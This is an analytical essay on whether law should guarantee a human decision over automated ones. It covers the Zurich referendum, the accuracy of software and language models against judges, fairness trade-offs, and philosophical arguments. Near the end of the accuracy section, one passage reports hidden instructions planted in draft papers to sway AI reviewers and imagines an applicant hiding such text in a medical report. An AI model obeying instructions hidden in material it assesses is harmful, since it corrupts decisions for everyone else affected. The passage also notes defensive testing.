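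The right-wing Swiss People's Party and the centre-right FDP rejected both texts. They wanted the federation to settle the matter, and the FDP's Isabel Garcia warned of a patchwork of cantonal rules in a field where technology changes quickly. Both parties also objected to the cost of keeping paper channels open and limiting automation. Garcia expected the canton to have to cut back automated processes it already used, which is hard to reconcile with Yuste's statement that Zurich had no fully automated decisions of the relevant kind. The government (Regierungsrat Zürich) also expected considerable extra costs, but acknowledged that nobody could estimate them reliably before the details were settled.

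Jacqueline Fehr, the minister responsible, made the main argument against constitutional rank. She told parliament that the important choices are made in ordinary legislation, such as how many tools to give the police and how far these may intrude on everyone else. Legislators have to weigh such interests against each other, which an absolute right would prevent. This is a strong objection to the initiative's right to be forgotten, which Fehr used as an example. It is weaker against the counter-proposal, whose wording, she accepted, left room for exceptions.

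The government also argued that the right not to be judged by a machine was already being introduced, because a revised data protection law would create a public register of algorithmic systems that can affect fundamental rights. The register would let people find out that a system exists, which many claimants never learn, but it would not entitle anyone to a human decision, reasons or an appeal.

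#### The result

On 30 November 2025, 74.61% voted against the initiative and 55.63% against the counter-proposal, on a turnout of about 46% (University of Fribourg, *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025*, 2025). Among voters who answered the question of which text should prevail if both passed, 72.06% chose the counter-proposal.

The result shows little about what voters thought of the clause on machines, because each text combined it with other demands. A voter who wanted a human to decide might have voted no because of the cost of offline services. The clause also does not seem to have dominated public attention. Swissinfo's *Voters prevent Zurich from imposing 30km/h limit on main roads* lists three of the counter-proposal's five points in its account of the result and does not mention algorithms.

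### Geneva and Neuchâtel

Supporters of the counter-proposal in Zurich had expected voters to back digital integrity because two other cantons had already done so. Geneva added it to its constitution in June 2023 and Neuchâtel in November 2024, each with more than 90% in favour. Krähenmann had predicted a crushing defeat for the opponents.

Neither of the successful texts included a right not to be judged by a machine. According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, their protections include the right to be forgotten online, protection against the misuse of data, and the right to an offline life. The parties in Geneva and Neuchâtel were almost unanimously in favour, while in Zurich the government and two large parties campaigned against both texts, so the defeat of the Zurich proposals can't simply be attributed to their clause on machines.

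The right to an offline life protects people only indirectly against automated decisions. Someone in Geneva can apply for a benefit on paper, but the office could scan the form and let software decide. Alexander Barclay, the canton's delegate for digital policy, who helped draft the text, expects judges to develop the meaning of digital integrity over time. They might interpret it to include a right to a human decision, though the listed examples offer little support for that.

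Swiss lawyers disagree about whether the new right to digital integrity was necessary. Florence Guillaume, a law professor at the University of Neuchâtel, supports it because she thinks the digital world has its own dynamics, especially for reputation, identity and data protection. Her colleague Pascal Mahon thinks the federal constitution's right to life and personal freedom already covers general violations of digital integrity. In 2023 the federal parliament rejected a proposal to add the right to the national constitution, and one member called it "more symbolic than useful".

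As Regierungsrat Zürich explains, a right in a cantonal constitution has independent meaning only if it goes further than the federal constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither text contains anything like a clear right to a human decision, so such a right would have met this condition more easily than a right to information security.

### The Greek proposal

Greece may become one of the first countries to mention AI in its national constitution. In 2026 the governing party, New Democracy, included a clause on AI in its plans to revise the constitution. The clause sets out the general aim that AI should serve individual freedom and the well-being of society.

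The Greek guarantee is still a proposal. Under Article 110 of the Greek constitution, one parliament decides which provisions need revision, and the next elected parliament settles the new text. One of the two must approve by three-fifths of all members (180 of 300), and the other needs only an absolute majority.

The clause states an aim but does not specify what an authority owes a particular person, so it would not by itself give anyone an enforceable right to a human decision, reasons or an appeal. Greek courts, which must refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes, could use the clause to interpret other rights, but a government could defend almost any efficient system as serving the well-being of society. Article 20 would be far more useful to someone facing an automated decision, because it already guarantees a hearing before the administration takes a measure against a person's rights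 or interests, with no exception for measures decided by software.

### Is a human right to a human decision emerging?

Yuval Shany, a professor of international law and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, argues that a right to a human decision-maker is emerging in international human rights law. Data protection laws restrict solely automated decisions, and many AI policies call for human oversight. Existing human rights also seem to assume human decision-makers. The guarantee of an impartial tribunal, for example, dates from a time when only people could sit on one. On this view, an explicit right would combine protections scattered across different areas of law and extend them to people whose countries have no rule like Article 22.

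It is doubtful that such a right exists yet. Without a treaty, a rule binds states in general only if most of them follow it because they consider themselves legally obliged to. Many of the documents that support human oversight are non-binding guidelines. The binding rules usually let a legislature authorise automation, and Convention 108+ requires only that the authority consider the person's views. The states that negotiated the Framework Convention on AI could have recognised the right in 2024, but according to the explanatory report, they did not intend to create new human rights.

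Supporters can reply that new human rights often start this way. The UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022, half a century after governments began discussing one. But by then more than 100 countries had given the environment some protection in their constitutions. The right to a human decision has no comparable support in constitutions, and voters in Zurich rejected a mild version of it. For now, Shany's argument is stronger as a case for adopting the right than as a description of the law.

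### What constitutional rank adds

The best argument for giving safeguards constitutional rank is how easily legislatures can change those in ordinary law. The British Parliament replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR by ordinary statute, so most automated decisions no longer need special authorisation. The European Commission proposed loosening the EU version of the article in a bill presented as a simplification. France had restricted decisions based solely on automated profiles since 1978, but in 2018 its parliament allowed the administration to use algorithms much more widely.

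The French case also shows that a constitution can set a minimum level of protection and leave the rest to politics. The Constitutional Council let parliament allow more automation, but it reviewed the conditions before the law took effect and added a limit on self-learning systems. Officials cannot avoid this limit by changing their guidelines. If a later parliament abolished the explanations and appeals, the Council might strike down the change, because these safeguards were among its reasons for upholding the law.

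A constitutional minimum matters most when the legislature supports a harmful scheme. If Australia's Parliament had legalised income averaging, a constitutional right to see and answer the evidence would still have given Robodebt's victims an argument against it. Australia has no national bill of rights, so they would have depended largely on the protections Parliament chose to leave them.

However, legislative change can also strengthen protection. The British reform also applied the same safeguards to all significant automated decisions. If the old Article 22 had been in a constitution, Parliament would have needed a constitutional amendment to make that exchange. People who think the exchange was a bad one will see this as an advantage, but the same requirement would have hindered a good exchange just as much.

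Some constitutions are harder to amend than others. In Zurich, an amendment needs a majority in a popular vote. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, or 38 of 50. A mistaken clause on AI could be corrected within a few years in Zurich but might last for generations in the United States.

Technology can make a clause outdated much sooner than that. The French ruling of 2018 and the EU ruling of 2022 target systems that revise their own rules while in use, which many current systems don't do. An office can train a statistical model on old cases, approve it and leave it unchanged for a year, and a language model's weights normally stay fixed between updates. Read literally, the ban on self-revising algorithms would allow such a model even if nobody could explain its results. It would also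 forbid a simple program that adjusted a single threshold every night without approval, even if anyone could follow what it did.

The French duty to explain each result has proved more durable, because it does not depend on how the software learns and so also applies to the unchanged model. The German court's approach is similarly durable, because its requirements depend on how deeply an analysis intrudes on people. The court based it on a right it had recognised in 1983 in a case about a census, decades before police forces bought the software.

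When a constitutional guarantee has open wording, officials and claimants may not know what it requires until a court rules. Litigation over Idaho's budget tool began in 2012 and was still going on in 2025, although due process had applied throughout. A statute can set deadlines, name the office that must reply and require tests before a system goes into use. Few constitutions contain such details, which legislators would have to revise too often.

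The case for constitutional rank is strongest for the rights to reasons, to be heard and to contest a decision, because they can be stated without mentioning algorithms and courts already know how to apply them. A right to a human decision is harder to draft, because the text must say which decisions it covers and how much a person has to contribute to them. Zurich's counter-proposal left both questions largely to later legislation, so its clause would have protected people about as well as that legislation did.

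## Whether machine decisions are more accurate than human ones

A court applying the *Mathews* test needs to know how often a procedure produces wrong decisions, and so does a legislature that wants to exempt accurate software from human review. But nobody can count errors without knowing the right answers, and some decisions have no agreed right answer.

### What counts as a right answer

Some decisions depend on predicting an event. A bail judge estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, and later events can show whether these estimates are accurate. One case proves little, because a defendant with a 20% risk of missing court may or may not turn up. But if the estimate is accurate, about 200 of 1,000 such defendants should miss court.

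Some decisions establish a fact, such as what a claimant earned in March. The right answer exists before anyone decides, although finding it may take payslips or bank statements. Much the same is true when an official applies a clear rule to agreed facts, since competent lawyers should all reach the same result.

Officials also apply contestable standards, for example when they decide whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse for missing an interview. Two officials can agree on all the facts and the statute's wording and still disagree about the excuse, and no document or later event will show who was right. Researchers can measure how often decision-makers agree with each other or with experts, but agreement is only a proxy for accuracy. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 questions on contract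 law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred a language model's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is good evidence that the model explains law well, but it does not show how often a court would be right to follow it.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

Bail records can show that a release was a mistake but not that a detention was, because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released. This makes it hard to test whether software is more accurate than judges, since it would release some of the people judges jailed.

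Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reduced this problem by using differences in leniency between judges who see similar cases. They studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a statistical model to predict who would miss court.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 14 miss court. Because the lenient judge released all 90, the researchers know which of them missed court and can work out what would have happened if the software had jailed the ten it rated riskiest. If seven of those ten missed court, then 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80.

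The researchers combined comparisons of this kind with simulations that estimated the missing outcomes. They concluded that the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. The judges' errors thus came partly from misjudging who was risky, not only from being too strict or too lenient overall.

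The data are more than a decade old, and the gains were estimated in a simulation rather than measured in a court that used the model. A judge may also have had reasons that the model did not account for, such as a defendant's sick child. Later research on judges who override risk scores found that most judges in one American city did worse than the software, while a judge in Wisconsin did better than the software used there.

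Not all prediction software performs as well as the New York model. According to *Psychological AI*, the commercial tool COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In the best-known experiment, published by Dressel and Farid in 2018, COMPAS was right in about 65% of cases and the workers' majority verdict was right in 67%. But the workers learned after each prediction whether it was correct. In 2020, other researchers repeated the experiment without this feedback, and software did better than people. Bail judges work under conditions closer to the second experiment, since they rarely learn how their cases turned out.

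### How much depends on the judge

The economist Mullainathan notes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. "Refugee Roulette" (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, reported that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

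Differences this large imply many errors, even though nobody can check the individual claims. Suppose each judge heard 100 cases, and *s* of the applicants in each group deserved asylum. The strict judge must have been wrong in at least |*s* − 5| cases and the generous judge in at least |88 − *s*|. Whatever *s* is, the two judges together made at least 83 errors in 200 cases, or 41.5%.

This calculation assumes that every claim has one right answer. If the legal definition of a refugee leaves room for judgement, part of the gap is disagreement between judges rather than error, but an applicant's safety would still depend on which judge happened to get the file.

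Applying a single model to everyone would remove the differences between judges, but consistent decisions can still be inaccurate, as they would be if software refused every claim. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) makes a better argument for software by pointing out that users can measure a model's uncertainty and choose when to rely on it. For example, an office can give a model the same file 100 times and set the case aside if the answers vary.

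### Language models against federal judges

The most direct comparisons of language models with judges come from the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran. In *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case closely followed the real prosecution of a Yugoslav general. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and in others he ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent supported his conviction in half the versions and undermined it in the other half.

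The defendant's legally irrelevant attitude influenced the judges, who gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the attitude, as law students had done in another version of the experiment.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary dispute. A woman suffered severe injuries in a car her friend was driving. Her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. In half the versions, the case was in Wyoming, where a simple rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it was in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran took this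 to mean the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 chose the designers' answer in all 200 runs, whereas 61 federal judges chose it in 52% of cases. Sympathy for either party made no clear difference this time. But the judges seemed reluctant to cap the damages. They did so in 31% of cases, although the designers' answer required it in 46%.

These figures exaggerate the model's lead. The judges had 50 minutes and no law clerks, and the 200 runs came from one model answering eight versions of the case 25 times each. More importantly, Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. Its text and precedents let a judge consider other connections, so a judge who chose the state of the accident may have used legitimate discretion. The Wyoming results can therefore fairly be called a measure of accuracy, but the South Dakota score partly measures agreement with the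 test's designers.

The model was also given every relevant legal text. Models that have to find or remember the law sometimes invent it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving false AI output such as invented cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. Growing use of AI probably explains part of the increase, but the paper reports that invented citations did not consistently become rarer across eight generations of ChatGPT models. A public authority can reduce this risk by supplying the statute and checking each citation against a database.

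### Models on what is "reasonable"

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions with no single correct answer to 26 language models and 500 people. About half the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. The models' answers generally fell within the range of human answers but varied much less. For example, most models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat.

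The models' answers also tended to favour the government. The median answer for how long the government could reasonably detain an immigrant before removal was 90 days among the models and 10 among people. For the time allowed before a criminal trial, the median was 12 weeks among the models and 6 among people. The models' overall pattern of answers was closest to that of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated.

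This doesn't prove that the models were wrong. American law normally gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, so the models may have repeated that rule while people gave their own opinions. But the uniformity matters if the state adopts one of these models, because it would apply one contestable view to every case, whereas officials who disagree about what is reasonable bring both strict and generous views to their decisions.

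### What governments have measured

Official evaluations contain more evidence on time and money than on accuracy. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers the British tool that summarises asylum interviews. Officials using the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results for both groups.

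But specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The similar quality was therefore found only after someone else had removed the bad summaries. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that nobody knows how the bad summaries were distributed by nationality, language or case complexity.

The tool went into regular use in April 2026. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question about missing and inaccurate information, relies on officials to read all the evidence themselves. It does not mention specialists checking each summary in advance. If officials read everything, they should catch most omissions, but they will save less time than the trial suggested.

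Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a statistical model since May 2022 to flag possible fraud in applications for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model is reportedly three times more effective at finding high-risk claims than manual sampling, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. That is a low standard, because an experienced investigator would also do better than a sample. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports estimated savings of £4.4 million. By comparison, the department paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

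IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, was assured that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor, but could not publish the evidence because it is classified. Leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal error rates, since other facts, such as a short employment record, can be more common among recent immigrants. To find out whether the error rates are equal, the department has to compare the results for each group.

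### The same error rate with different harms

Suppose software reviews 10,000 benefit claimants once a year for ten years and wrongly refuses 5% each time. The errors could fall at random, or the software could be unable to handle irregular earnings and so refuse the same 500 people every year.

| | Errors scattered at random | Errors on the same claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in ten years | 5,000 | 5,000 |
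| People never wrongly refused | About 5,990 | 9,500 |
| People wrongly refused once | About 3,150 | 0 |
| People wrongly refused two to nine times | About 860 | 0 |
| People wrongly refused every time | Practically none | 500 |

A benefits office with an overall error rate of 5% may be making random errors, or its software may always misread the same kind of earnings. Applying again succeeds 95% of the time if the errors are random, but never if the software repeats the same mistake. A person who loses one year's benefit may be able to borrow from relatives, but someone who loses it for ten years in a row is effectively excluded from the welfare state. Errors with a common cause are, however, easier to correct together. Because the overall rate does not show which kind of error is occurring, the office has to test different kinds of claimants separately.

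The pattern was extreme in GPT-4.1, an older model that Posner and Saran also tested. It gave the designers' answer in 50% of runs, about as often as the judges, but it was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule. It apparently applied the law of the parties' home state whatever the rule required. A Wyoming litigant would have had no chance of a correct decision, compared with a 50% chance from a coin toss.

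The type of error also matters. Two asylum offices might each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If one wrongly refuses 45 refugees and wrongly accepts five other applicants, while the other wrongly refuses five refugees and wrongly accepts 45 other applicants, the first sends nine times as many refugees back to danger.

### Calibration against equal error rates

A risk score is calibrated if the predicted event happens in about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk. One might also want people who would not reoffend to have the same chance of a high score, whatever their group. These two aims conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates.

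Suppose 60% of people with a high score and 20% of those with a low score reoffend, in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 500 | 250 |
| People with a low score | 500 | 750 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| High scores among those who do not reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Low scores among those who reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

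The score means the same thing in both groups, yet harmless members of group A are more than twice as likely to get a high one. This follows from an equation. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high scorers who reoffend, *m* the share of reoffenders with a low score and *f* the share of non-reoffenders with a high score. Then

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

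If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the predictions are perfect. A court could equalise *f* by releasing some high scorers from group A, but it would then treat people with the same 60% risk differently because of their group. A human judge who detains people according to risk faces the same conflict.

Better predictions reduce the conflict. If 90% of high scorers reoffended and the score missed 10% of reoffenders, *f* would be 6.7% in group A and 4.3% in group B. The gap would shrink from 19 percentage points to about two. But *p* may be misleading, because police records show who was arrested rather than who committed a crime.

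This conflict was central to the dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black people but only 23.5% of white people as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant a similar risk for both groups. Both claims can be true at once. A later British project, *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, describes reoffending models that outperform existing tools and satisfy "at least one definition of fairness", but a government cannot choose between definitions on accuracy alone.

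Many scores may not even be calibrated within each group. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that developers rarely check this. They also see a risk in withholding a model's uncertain predictions from officials. Uncertainty is often greatest for groups with few past records, so their members would more often wait for a decision from an unaided official, who cannot predict outcomes any better than the software can.

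### Drift and manipulation

The result of an accuracy test applies only to the conditions tested. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a test of three AI systems on 60 problems in Indian contract law. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, answered all 20 questions on the formation of contracts correctly. On ten questions about a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The errors tended to repeat the law from before the amendment. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the errors have a plausible cause, since older law takes up more of the text from which models learn. Supplying the new statute with the question may solve the problem.

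Drift is harder to correct in a model that predicts behaviour. If a city starts sending text reminders, defendants with a predicted 20% risk of missing court might miss it only 15% of the time. The model may still rank defendants correctly by risk, but a fixed cut-off would jail too many of them. To update the model, the city needs recent outcomes, and it will have none for the people it jailed because of the model's predictions.

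Applicants can also change their behaviour or their arguments to suit the software. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 model configurations judged 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments, and the researchers assigned them to sides at random. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of cases, depending on the judge, whereas each advocate would have won half if their quality made no difference. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

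A good advocate may find a legal point that the other missed, so the result is not necessarily a fault. But the advantage changed little when all the advocates received a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that presentation mattered too. The larger commercial models were swayed less than most of the others. Human judges also respond to good lawyers, but the experiment did not measure how much. With software, however, an applicant can test hundreds of versions of a letter on a similar model before sending the one that works best.

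People can manipulate an AI system with hidden instructions instead of arguments. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 draft research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment. A benefit applicant could hide similar text in a medical report, where a human reader would not see it. Authorities can remove hidden text and test their systems with such attacks before an applicant tries one.

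### Where machines are ahead

Software is more accurate than people when reliable records settle the facts, the rule leaves no discretion, and someone has checked the code against the law. The failures of Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software are consistent with this, because both systems inferred people's earnings from averages when they needed the actual figures. The British trials do not show that software improves decisions about facts that depend on testimony, such as whether an asylum seeker's account is true.

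A well-built statistical model can rank defendants by risk more accurately than most judges. The evidence does not cover every commercial product, and a model that has not been retested for several years may no longer outperform judges. An accurate ranking also does not determine how much risk justifies jail.

The strongest language models already apply clear legal rules better than judges under time pressure, at least when the models have all the documents. The newest models in Posner and Saran's experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, and current ones are more capable. But legal work also includes finding the documents and noticing what is missing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of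 its employees, although these tasks did not involve deciding legal cases.

People disagree about whether machines are better than humans at applying contestable standards. If a judge refuses to cap an injured woman's damages because the cap seems unjust, some lawyers will call this an error and others good judging. More capable models could apply any chosen view of the judge's role more reliably, but lawyers would still disagree about which view to choose. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon.

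## Which rights survive if machines decide more accurately

Suppose a government had software that made fewer mistakes than its officials for every identifiable group, such as recent immigrants or people with irregular work. This only makes sense for decisions that have a right answer. Keeping human decision-makers for those decisions would need a justification other than accuracy.

More accurate software would still get some cases wrong that officials would have decided correctly. Suppose officials get 60 of 1,000 claims wrong and the software gets 10 wrong, including four that the officials would also have got wrong. Switching to the software then corrects 56 decisions but introduces six new errors. The office cannot protect those six claimants in advance. Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a decision-maker who knew where a rule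 would fail could correct it there.

### Huq's case against a general right

Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none justifies it in general. He dismisses accuracy first. The US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct decision, even for prisoners who say they are innocent. Due process requires a procedure that keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low, so if software does that better than people, accuracy is a reason to use the software.

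Huq illustrates the danger of human discretion with federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that the sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities increased too. But a sentence outside the guidelines is not necessarily wrong, so these findings are better evidence of inconsistency than of error.

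Huq takes more seriously the interest that the affected person may have in taking part in the decision. Criminal defendants in the United States may represent themselves even if this harms their case, which suggests that the law values participation for its own sake. Huq replies that most defendants use a lawyer, and that the Constitution then protects their choice of representative rather than their personal involvement. He also doubts that facing an official is good for anyone's dignity. A welfare claimant may have to reveal embarrassing facts to a powerful stranger who dislikes her and decides her case in minutes. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The wish for a human listener may be a habit that later generations won't share.

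People also take part so that they can supply information. Huq answers that if the law makes only a fixed list of facts relevant, an unexpected fact cannot change the result. Huq adds that if the software lacks a relevant fact, the government should add it for everyone instead of relying on individual reviews. This answer is incomplete because even if a statute makes only one fact relevant, such as where a tenant lives, the evidence for that fact can take forms that no designer foresaw, such as a hospital's discharge letter.

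The third ground concerns how the state acts. Some people think that coercion must rest on stated reasons, or that the state must treat everyone as an individual. Huq observes that the state often acts lawfully without giving reasons, for example when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that designers build reasons into software when they choose its data and aim.

On individual treatment, he distinguishes predictions from findings about the past. Suppose a computer's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone looking at it would notice if it were red, but someone who knew only that figure would still believe it was blue. Such statistical evidence may be good enough for a prediction, but penalties based on it do not deter. If 99 of 100 people with a given pattern of records cheat, software that penalises everyone with the pattern is right 99% of the time. But the one honest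 person gets the same penalty, so she gains nothing by being honest.

Huq regards the loss of deterrence as the state's problem rather than the individual's. That is hard to accept, because individuals also have an interest in being able to avoid a penalty by obeying the law. But protecting that interest requires the state to have evidence about their own conduct, which software can use as well as an official can.

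Last, Huq considers effects beyond the individual case, such as that human decision-makers might slow the state down or might keep the law open to change, since conventional prediction software needs a fully specified aim. He thinks other institutions can achieve these effects more reliably than individuals who happen to assert their rights. Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, similarly concludes that the right has failed to achieve any of its aims, from accuracy to dignity. He would rather protect human agency in other ways, such as involving people before and after an automated decision.

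Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He excludes machines from decisions with an ethical component, but he bases this limit on what the technology could do when he wrote in 2020, before language models could discuss a contestable standard and write reasons for applying it. If machines continue to improve, his technical limits may disappear, and he offers no moral principle to replace them.

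### Taking part in the decision

Defenders of participation justify it as part of treating someone as a person, without claiming that it makes decisions more accurate. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that denying them the opportunity denies their self-worth. The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe holds that being a person rather than a thing means at least that others consult you about what they do with you. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron contrasts applying a law to someone with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a derelict house, because a person has a point of view on the matter that a court has to consider.

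It is unclear whether any of this requires a human listener. Software can now invite a claimant to explain herself, ask about gaps in her story and change the result if she has a good answer. If participation means being able to influence a decision by giving reasons, she has participated. If it means that someone has understood her, the answer depends on whether the software understands anything, which philosophers dispute. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* presents the human encounter as something considered essential in legal decision-making to feeling heard. But feelings may change, and in experiments the preference for human judges came largely from a belief that humans were more accurate. Waldron's argument is about how the state should treat people, so it doesn't depend on how they feel.

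Whether the right to a hearing survives also depends on why the software is accurate. If it makes few mistakes because it asks claimants for their side of the story, abolishing the hearing would make it less accurate. If it already has every relevant fact, a hearing could hardly change the decision and would be little more than a formality. It could still express respect, but only if the office told people how little it could affect.

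Huq admits that he may have no complete answer to one version of the participation argument. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan holds that people take part in legal proceedings as morally responsible and equal citizens, and that the law's claim to their allegiance rests on this. Showing that machines make fewer errors cannot refute Allan's view, and Huq says only that he does not find it compelling as a general matter. Even if Allan is right that citizens must participate, it takes a further argument to show that a machine can't hear their case.

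Appeals to dignity do not settle the question, because the word has several meanings. Cen and Raghavan distinguish inherent worth, which nobody can lose, from recognition, which requires society to respect what is particular about each person. A careless official can fail to give that recognition, just as software can. Tamez and Symons add the dignity of judicial office, which can diminish, unlike a judge's human dignity. A legislature might keep human judges to protect the standing of its courts, but that would not give a claimant a right to a human judge.

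### Judges who could be in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should also be liable to be judged. They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A human juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day face a jury for the same offence. This possibility makes her think "there but for the grace of God go I", and it makes the verdict part of how a community governs itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim it is why juries came into existence.

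The role-reversibility argument does not depend on accuracy, so more accurate software does not weaken it. A follow-up paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), describes it as a principled reason to keep some judgements human even if machines become demonstrably better in every utilitarian sense.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends another way. One such end might be restraint, since a judge who lives under the criminal law has a reason not to interpret it more harshly than she would want for herself. Software has no interests that could tempt it to favour others like itself, so role reversal may be necessary only for human judges.

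The argument also fits some decisions much better than others. Any juror could face a criminal charge, but an immigration officer would never need a visa for her own country, and a senior tax official is unlikely to need a housing allowance. States have automated visa and benefit decisions more readily than criminal verdicts, so the argument is weakest where people most often face automated decisions.

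Henderson and Brennan-Marquez answer that role reversal makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A programmer could write a rule that halves the debts of people who are seriously ill, but a sick person would then be entitled to the reduction. On this view, mercy is a response to someone who has no claim to it. Huq objects that mercy is therefore a poor basis for a right. The objection only partly succeeds, since a prisoner who has no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask someone who can grant one.

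An official can show mercy without making the original decision, though. Software could calculate a debt correctly, and an official could then forgive it. This would keep the calculation accurate and put a human where Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's argument requires one. It would do little for a person whose claim the software had wrongly refused, because she is asking for something the law already entitles her to.

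### The right to be an exception

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends an ideal he calls individual justice. It requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model cannot do this, because it treats everyone with the same recorded characteristics alike. Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice.

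Officials generalise too. An official who suspects that two adults sharing a car are a couple is relying on what he knows about other people. But he can notice that a case is unusual and assess it afresh, which a conventional model with a fixed list of inputs cannot do. Binns acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that uneven use of human judgement creates its own inequality. If an office has time to examine only 200 of 10,000 refusals closely and spends it on claimants with lawyers, the other claimants get only the software's decision.

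Cen and Raghavan reach a similar ideal without requiring human involvement. They argue that nobody should presume a rule fits a particular person merely because it is accurate on average. Before harming someone based on a data-driven rule, a decision-maker must take care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the harm is greater. They compare this with *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because a jury has to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

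More data about a person can reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing facts, but not the uncertainty about what has not yet happened, including what the person will choose to do. Sometimes more detail makes a prediction less reliable, because fewer past cases resemble the new one. Cen and Raghavan imagine a state that decides at birth whether to confine a child for life because of murders the child might commit. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth could not justify the confinement, because too much would remain unknown.

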